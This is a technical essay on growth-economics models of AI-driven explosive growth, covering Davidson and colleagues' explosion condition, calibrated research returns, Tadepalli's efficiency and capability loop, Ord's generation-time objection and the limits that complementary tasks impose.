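output = A × capital^α × labour^(1−α).

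AI does a fraction f_Y of the labour in goods production, and f_S, f_H and f_A of the work in software, hardware and general research. If people invest a steady share of output, 1% more output eventually brings 1% more chips and 1% more ordinary capital.

The easiest way to see the explosion condition is to follow an extra 1% of AI labour once round each loop.

| Where the extra AI labour works | What happens in the long run | Further rise in AI labour |
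|---|---|---|
| Software research | Software improves | f_S × r_S % |
| Hardware research | Chips improve | f_H × r_H % |
| Goods production | Output rises and buys more chips | f_Y % |
| General research | TFP rises, then investment and output, which buys more chips | f_A × r_A ÷ (1 − α) % |

If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before. Growth therefore explodes when

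f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A ÷ (1 − α) > 1.

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra investment that higher productivity brings, as in Zeira's model. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition is equivalent to Aghion and colleagues' Cobb-Douglas condition. The two also share the extreme case in which AI does all the work in goods production. Then f_Y alone equals one, and automating any research at all leads to explosive growth.

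### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. The software figure comes from studies of chess engines and computer vision. The other two are based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, which are 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues set labour's share of income, 1 − α, at 0.6.

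With these numbers the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A > 1.

If AI does the same fraction of the work in every activity listed in a row, and none elsewhere, the thresholds are as follows.

| Where AI works | Fraction of the work needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Goods production and all three kinds of research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
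| Goods production and general research | 65% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |
| General research alone | No fraction is enough |

The fourth row is close to the result of a model with only one kind of research. Adding software and hardware research lowers the threshold from 65% to 13%, and hardware accounts for most of the drop. When AI does 13% of everything, hardware research supplies two thirds of the total feedback, goods production and software research supply 13% each, and general research supplies 7%.

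An economy just below the threshold would already be growing very fast. If the number of people in every activity grows 1% a year, the same equations give long-run GDP growth of about 1.5% a year without AI, 2.3% if AI does 5% of all work, 5.6% if it does 10%, and 14% if it does 12%. A small error in the calibration can therefore change the predicted long-run growth rate from finite to infinite, but it makes less difference to growth in the decades before the economy would reach either rate.

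The 17% and 20% thresholds apply to technology, not GDP. If AI did nothing in goods production or general research, chips would keep improving, but the growing supply of AI labour would have no work outside the laboratories that improve AI, and output would not rise. If AI did even 1% of the work elsewhere, unlimited AI labour would raise output without limit, provided the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. This elasticity is a strong assumption, and Davidson and colleagues replace it with complementary tasks in some of their simulations.

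### Why general research matters so little

General research covers biology, energy and most of manufacturing. Automating a task in general research adds about half as much to the feedback as automating one in software research, and about a ninth as much as automating one in hardware research. If AI did no general research, the threshold for the other three activities would rise only from 13.3% to 14.3%.

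The main reason is the low return, 0.32 compared with 5 for hardware. The feedback to AI research is also less direct. A better chip runs more AI researchers at once, but a better fertiliser helps AI research only after it has made the economy richer and someone has spent part of the gain on chips.

A single field contributes even less. Suppose medicine accounts for a constant 18% of spending and medical research has the same r of 0.32. Automating all medical research would then add 0.18 × 0.32 ÷ 0.6 = 0.096 to the sum, as much as automating another two percentage points of chip research.

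A field that has little effect on the threshold can still greatly improve living standards. Faster medical research, for example, would lengthen lives and raise GDP even if it never fed back into AI. The model also draws a rather sharp line between hardware and everything else. New materials can improve chips, and data centres need electricity, so some of what the model counts as general research could speed up AI without the economy having to grow first. If power supply became the main limit on computing, energy research should have a stronger link to AI progress than it has in the model.

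### How firm are the three returns?

The software figure is based on a simple ratio. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that when technology and research inputs both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If software becomes 20% more efficient each year while the field's research effort also grows 20% a year, r is one. Growth is rarely that steady, and the ratio can mislead when researchers duplicate much of each other's work. The alternative is a statistical model with random shocks to progress, but Erdil and colleagues found that its estimates depend substantially on the assumed pattern of the shocks.

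Estimates vary widely across kinds of software. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists figures from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers. None of these programs is a large language model. A chess programmer can test a new idea by playing two versions against each other overnight, while a new way of training a language model may need an expensive experiment on thousands of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares earlier estimates with newer ones by Ho and Whitfill, which are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end is slightly above 1.

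Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate a return of about 5 for chips, but only when they count everything that chip companies put into research. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the return to thinking alone is about 3. They raise this figure because better chips can also train more capable models, and lower it because the easy improvements are running out, ending up at about 4. Many experts think the current way of making chips is approaching physical limits, which would lower the return further.

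The next table shows what happens to the thresholds if one return changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change in returns | All four activities | Software and hardware research | Hardware alone | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Software 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 18% | 20% | Never |
| Software 1.9 instead of 1 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 53% |
| Hardware 3 instead of 5 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
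| Hardware 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| General research 1 instead of 0.32 | 12% | 17% | 20% | 100% |

The software return determines whether AI software could set off an explosion by itself, but it affects little else. The low thresholds for explosive growth depend on the hardware return. If limits on chip-making reduced that return to one, AI would have to do 28% of all work for growth to become explosive, twice as much as in the original calibration.

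For general research, economists disagree about what the low figure means. Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated how US firms produce new knowledge and found that they produce more when they already have more knowledge. In the equations above, that would put β below one, so r could be one or higher. Something other than a shortage of easy ideas would then have to explain the fall in research productivity. Results for firms may not carry over to the whole economy, since one firm's gain can be its rival's loss.

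The return of 0.32 could also be too high for biology, energy and manufacturing, because it comes from productivity figures for the whole economy, which already include computing. If computing supplied 0.4 of the 1.5 percentage points of annual TFP growth, as the fall in computer prices suggests, the return for everything else would be about 0.23. That would raise the threshold only from 13.3% to 13.5%, so the error in the return would have to be much larger to make a material difference.

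### Measuring the returns at AI companies

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use data on AI development itself. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 given the uncertainty in the data. He measures mainly how much computing power a finished model needs to run, since that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. Most earlier estimates measured the computing power needed to train a model.

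Research tasks are complements in Tadepalli's model, so he adds a second requirement that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He infers the speed of this takeover from METR's time horizons and estimates the corresponding return at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges that span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all his other inputs together.

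Tadepalli's denominator counts only people, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also counts the computing power used in experiments. By their rough figures, staff, experimental computing and efficiency all triple each year, so r is 1. If research effort also tripled in Tadepalli's calculation, his r would fall to about 0.84. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would put their r at 2.1.

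They then estimate the strength of the software loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests of AI models into one scale. Their calculation runs as follows:

- Making training 1% more efficient has the same effect on capability as using 1% more computing power, which raises the index by about 0.065 points.
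- With an r of 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity.
- Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point.

The loop is therefore at most about 0.56 times as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would reduce the loop to 0.28 times the required strength. They also expect the loop to strengthen as models improve. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their speed-up at about twelvefold. An increase from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% threshold if the index rose by no more than seven points over the same period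 and total research effort rose as much as the staff's own productivity. Total effort probably rises less, because experiments also need computing power.

This loop is the software term, f_S × r_S, in Davidson and colleagues' condition, though the two papers measure it differently. For growth to explode, AI would have to do about 7% of the work in chip research, goods production and general research if that term is already 0.56, or about 11% if it is 0.28. So a software loop too weak to sustain itself could still contribute to explosive growth.

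Past data may also exaggerate what software research can achieve without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and computing power grew together, so estimates of r may credit researchers with gains that depended on larger computers. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With research effort tripling each year, those rates imply an r of 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones. The problem is most serious for an explosion in software alone, where the stock of chips stays fixed, and less serious when chip research and investment keep adding computing power.

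Progress in software may itself be uneven. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI research makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on that step would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the feedback loop can look self-sustaining for a while and then stall because its strength is not constant. They think AI may also get better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms without getting much better at the broader work that people pay for. AI research would then accelerate while f_Y and f_A stayed small.

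### Loops that take time

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the mathematical step from an eigenvalue above one to infinite output at a finite date. In models like that of Davidson and colleagues, each improvement instantly helps produce the next. In practice, someone must first design the improvement, train the model or build the factory. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

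An example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, because the researchers now run twice as fast. The third takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, computers are 16 times as fast after three and three quarter years, and their speed then grows 16-fold a year. This is extremely rapid exponential growth, but speed remains finite.

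Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will become infinite, since that depends on the returns at levels of technology no one has reached. A return above one is some evidence of an explosion, and a return below one is some evidence against it. He does not think this makes fast AI research safe, because even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

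The objection matters most for chips. Hardware has by far the largest coefficient in the condition, 5, but also some of the longest generation times. Ord estimates that a better way of training models takes months to develop, while a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. New chip designs arrive faster, but each one still has to be manufactured. The condition includes how strongly each loop feeds back but not how long it takes, so the field that lowers the automation threshold most may be one of the slowest to have an effect.

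## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: simulating full automation of software research alone

The explosion condition determines whether growth will eventually explode, but not when, so Davidson and colleagues simulate their economy over time to estimate the timing. Before the experiment starts, AI does none of the work, and software, chips, general technology and output each grow at a constant rate because the number of researchers keeps growing. AI's share of the tasks in each activity then jumps once to a new level and stays there.

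"Software" in this model means the efficiency of AI systems. Accounting packages and phone apps that people buy count as ordinary output.

### Five runs

For each run, the table's feedback column gives the sum of the four effects in the explosion condition, calculated using the paper's returns to research. Growth explodes if the sum is above one.

| AI's share of software research | AI's share of chip research, general research and goods production | Feedback | Output becomes infinite after |
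|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | Never; output grows as before |
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | About 9 years |

(The paper's text swaps the dates for 15% and 20%. The note to its figure has them right, since more automation can't delay the explosion.)

In the first run, AI takes over all research on AI software, and this has no effect on GDP, however efficient the software becomes. AI labour raises output only through the tasks that AI performs, and here its only task is to improve itself. A higher return to software research would make software improve faster but would not raise output either. Jones and Tonetti's 2% gain from infinitely productive software is larger than zero because they count the software that firms already use.

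Even a 5% share in the other activities matters, because the supply of AI labour grows enormously. With an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, a million times as much AI labour multiplies the effective workforce in each activity by 1,000,000^0.05, or about two. In goods production, that raises output by about 51% at once and doubles it once capital has caught up. In chip research, doubling the effort eventually makes chips 32 times as efficient. Better chips and higher output both add further to the supply of AI labour, so the loop repeats from a higher level.

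The explosion comes three years later with 20% automation everywhere than with full automation of software and 5% elsewhere, even though the feedback is stronger. This is probably because most of the feedback comes from a different technology in each case. With full automation of software, three quarters of it comes from software, which improves very quickly from the start. With 20% everywhere, two thirds comes from chips, which have historically improved much more slowly than AI software.

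### What the six years depend on

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the six-year result as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks. The six years also begin only when AI can do all the research on AI software. OpenAI's agents, which completed 46% of the company's research tasks lasting two to four hours, cannot do that yet.

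The result depends on a return to software research of about one. With 5% automation elsewhere, the other activities contribute 0.33 to the feedback, so growth never explodes if the software return is below 0.67. Tadepalli's range for that return, 0.45 to 2.52, includes values below 0.67.

Software also starts out improving at 110% a year, which amounts to a tripling when compounded continuously. This matches the evidence cited in the column that the computing power needed to train a model of given quality has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Tadepalli's average of four other estimates is lower, at 92%, or about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four, which includes only improvements that work equally well on small and large computers, is just 9% a year. If the rest of software progress came from methods that help only as computers grow, AI researchers working with a limited number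 of chips could not keep up the historical pace.

If every rate in the model were half as high, including the growth of research staff and the wear on machines, the explosion would take 12 years instead of six. The paper's appendix also includes a slower calibration.

The growth of research staff is harder to accept. With a return of one, software can improve steadily at 110% a year only if the number of software researchers also grows 110% a year, and in the simulations research staff keep growing at matching rates. A field that began with 10,000 researchers would have about 200 million after nine years and 440 billion after 16, which is more than 50 times the world's population. This hardly affects software in the six-year run, where AI does all the software research, but people still do most of it in the runs with 15% and 20% automation. Growth would still explode without the extra staff,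 because the condition for an explosion does not depend on the growth of human labour, but it would take longer.

As Tadepalli points out, Davidson and colleagues inferred the 110% from their calibration and did not measure it. Headcount at AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT, slower than the inferred threefold, and research and engineering staff across the wider sector have grown only about 23% a year. Even the laboratories' pace is credible only for a few years, not for 16.

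The investment rates, which Davidson and colleagues set at 41% and 25%, also affect only the timing. They help determine how soon extra output turns into extra chips and other capital, but they are not part of the explosion condition.

The results for the first few years after the jump also depend on a less visible assumption about the separate values of λ and β. Only their ratio, the return r = λ ÷ β, can be inferred from steady growth in the past. If both are 1, a tenfold rise in effort at first makes software improve ten times as fast. If both are 0.3, r is still 1, but the same rise in effort only doubles the pace. The simulated economy leaves its balanced growth path on the first day, and Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return to research away from such a path among the work still to do.

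Every improvement in the simulation is also available immediately, so Ord's objection that each round of improvement takes time applies here. For chips, six years may be too short to develop one new generation of manufacturing equipment.

Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to become infinite if the feedback is only slightly above one. Their column is about what is possible, and they say physical limits on building computers could slow the process.

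Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, even though they accept that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. The first run in the table is an extreme version of their view, in which capabilities explode and growth doesn't change.

Davidson and colleagues' baseline is closer to their explosive runs than it looks. In their equations, if the number of people in every activity grows 1% a year, long-run growth of 4–5% requires AI to do about 9% of all work, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. A forecast of moderately fast growth could therefore become an explosive one with about four more percentage points of automation, as long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one.

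### When human tasks become the bottleneck

An elasticity of one means that enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour. Davidson and colleagues drop this assumption in a second part of their analysis. They regard bottlenecks as important to the economics of AI and call their effect "endogenous dampening". As AI workers become abundant, each additional one adds less, until the growth they cause trails off.

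Let w be the percentage by which an activity's effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. With an elasticity of one, w is simply f, the automation share, however much AI labour there is. With complementary tasks it follows the rule that Aghion and colleagues derived for capital's share of income, with AI labour X in place of capital and L for human labour:

w ÷ (1 − w) = (f ÷ (1 − f))^(1/ε) × (X ÷ L)^(−(1 − ε)/ε).

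If AI can do half of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, w is 0.5 when AI labour equals human labour, 0.09 when AI labour is ten times human labour, and about 0.01 when it is a hundred times. At that point, doubling AI labour would raise effective labour by about half a percent.

Bottlenecks this strong would remove the explosion in the six-year run. Suppose AI still does all software research and 5% of everything else, but the tasks in those other activities are complements with an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited AI labour can then raise effective labour in each of those activities by at most 11% (a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95²). Chips eventually become 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. Output settles 17% above its old trend, including the gains from general research and extra capital.

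The next table repeats this calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity between tasks outside software research | Greatest long-run rise in output above the old trend |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | No limit; infinite after about 6 years |

As the elasticity rises from 0.9 to 1, the forecast goes from a doubling to a singularity. The ceiling rises this steeply only because the automation share is so small and never changes. In the earlier example from Aghion and colleagues' model, where machines did 90% of the tasks, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.9 was already so high that it hardly mattered.

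### How fast automation has to spread

If AI labour became a million times as abundant, companies would have strong reason to give it more tasks, so AI's share of other work would be unlikely to stay at 5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask how quickly automation has to spread for an extra unit of AI labour to remain as useful as it was at the start.

The answer follows from the formula for w. To keep w constant, the first factor has to rise as fast as the second one falls. This requires

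growth of f ÷ (1 − f) = (1 − ε) × growth of X ÷ L.

If AI labour grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year relative to human labour and the elasticity is 0.5, then the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, f ÷ (1 − f), has to grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year. The inverse ratio has to fall by about 39% each year, since e^(−0.5) = 0.61. If AI starts by doing half of all tasks, it would have to do 62% after one year, 73% after two and 92% after five.

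| Growth of AI labour relative to human labour (continuous, per year) | Required yearly fall, elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 22% | 5% |
| 100% | 55% | 39% | 10% |
| 200% | 80% | 63% | 18% |
| 300% | 91% | 78% | 26% |

Automation that spreads at this pace more than cancels the bottleneck. Suppose half of tasks are automated, the amounts of AI and human labour are equal, and AI labour then grows a hundredfold, which takes 4.6 years at 100% a year. If automation stops at half of tasks, effective labour doubles, whereas with an elasticity of one it would rise tenfold. If automation keeps pace and reaches 91% of tasks, effective labour rises 30-fold, because people can concentrate on the few tasks that still need them. In the long run, effective labour then grows as fast as AI labour, as it would if AI did every task.

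This is why Davidson and colleagues can say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding because the required pace rises with the growth of AI labour, which keeps accelerating in an explosion, so automation must keep accelerating too. Jones bases his cautious forecast on much the same arithmetic, since he expects growth to accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A rise in automation from 50% to 91% in under five years would meet his condition too. The two sides disagree about whether automation could advance that fast outside a computer.

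### Efficiency and range in AI research

There is some evidence on the pace for AI research itself. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress that most models of the software loop treat as one. *Efficiency* is how much research work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform.

He separates them because a model with a single measure of research effort lets quantity replace quality without limit. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the most accomplished researcher in the field. In his version, extra copies of an AI system don't help with a task that the system cannot perform.

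The table applies his formula, with his elasticity of 0.61, to a laboratory whose human staff alone would supply one unit of research effort.

| | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 11 | 207 |

When AI can do 50% of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises research effort by only about a third, because the remaining human tasks limit the total. Extending AI's range to 90% without adding AI labour also has a limited effect, since the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Total effort cannot exceed the sum of AI and human labour, which is 11 in that case.

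So the loop sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the slower of the two determines the loop's speed. Tadepalli keeps the number of chips and human researchers fixed, so his test is stricter than the one in Davidson and colleagues' model, where chip research and investment also add to AI labour.

There is no list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI has taken over, so he infers the pace of automation from METR's time horizons:

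- Since 2023, the best models' time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous rate of 193% a year.
- About 46% of that growth came from better software. He leaves out the rest, which came from additional computing power.
- He assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones. In METR's data on how long tasks take skilled people, long tasks become rare in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

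Multiplying these figures shows that better software alone shrinks the human share of AI research by about 69% a year. With research staff growing at a continuous rate of 86% a year, the loop requires a fall of only about 28% a year. In continuous rates, the share falls 3.45 times as fast as required, and this ratio is his capability return.

The return stays high enough to sustain the loop under either of two pessimistic assumptions alone. It drops to about 1.4 if long tasks are as common as the low end of his range implies, and to about 1.3 if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero). If both assumptions hold, the return is 0.5, and the human tasks would stall the loop.

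The estimate of how common long tasks are comes from very few observations. Of the 96 tasks in his sample, 15 take a person longer than four hours and none takes longer than 18.5. The best models have since reached longer horizons on METR's newer tasks, so the calculation now depends on tasks longer than any in the sample. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Work such as designing a good experiment has neither, and METR found current models poor at it. If such tasks stay with people however long they take, the human share of research will stop shrinking well before the formula predicts.

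In his simulations, efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion. Efficiency alone falls short in 37% of them, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produce one. His central estimate is so close to the threshold that reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining loop.

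His model may overstate the strength of the loop for two reasons. First, computing power in the model only runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments cannot slow them down. He calls such a shortage one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Second, the growth rates cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and most of the efficiency data goes back to 2012.

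Other choices in his model have the opposite effect. People always do some of the tasks, so the model cannot represent the full automation that Davidson and colleagues simulate. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would include only the efficiency gain at that task, though the AI might speed up the whole field.

### One good for everything

Nobody has a comparable measurement outside AI research. Tadepalli checks his figures against 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and finds that tasks become rarer with length at about the same rate. But the time horizons come from software and similar computer work, so they can't show how quickly AI will take over the work of nurses, electricians or laboratory technicians. In the six-year run, their work is part of the 5%.

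Davidson and colleagues also combine all of that work into one final good, as GATE does, so spending never shifts towards slow sectors. When simulated output becomes infinite after six years, so does the output of every good and service, including haircuts and hip operations.

If the model had separate goods, the same simulation could end differently. Suppose AI could do 5% of the work on average, but most of it in chip factories and almost none in care homes. The technological loop might run faster than in the paper, because automation would be concentrated where its feedback is strongest. But if families spent a growing share of their income on care, GDP growth could slow even as computing approached a singularity.

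The model also groups biology, energy and manufacturing into general research, with one stock of technology and one return, so 10% automation in materials science and none in medicine would look the same as 5% in both. Cunningham and colleagues list separate research sectors for software, hardware and data as a future extension of their model. Davidson and colleagues' simulations also lack a research sector for data, although AI systems learn from it.
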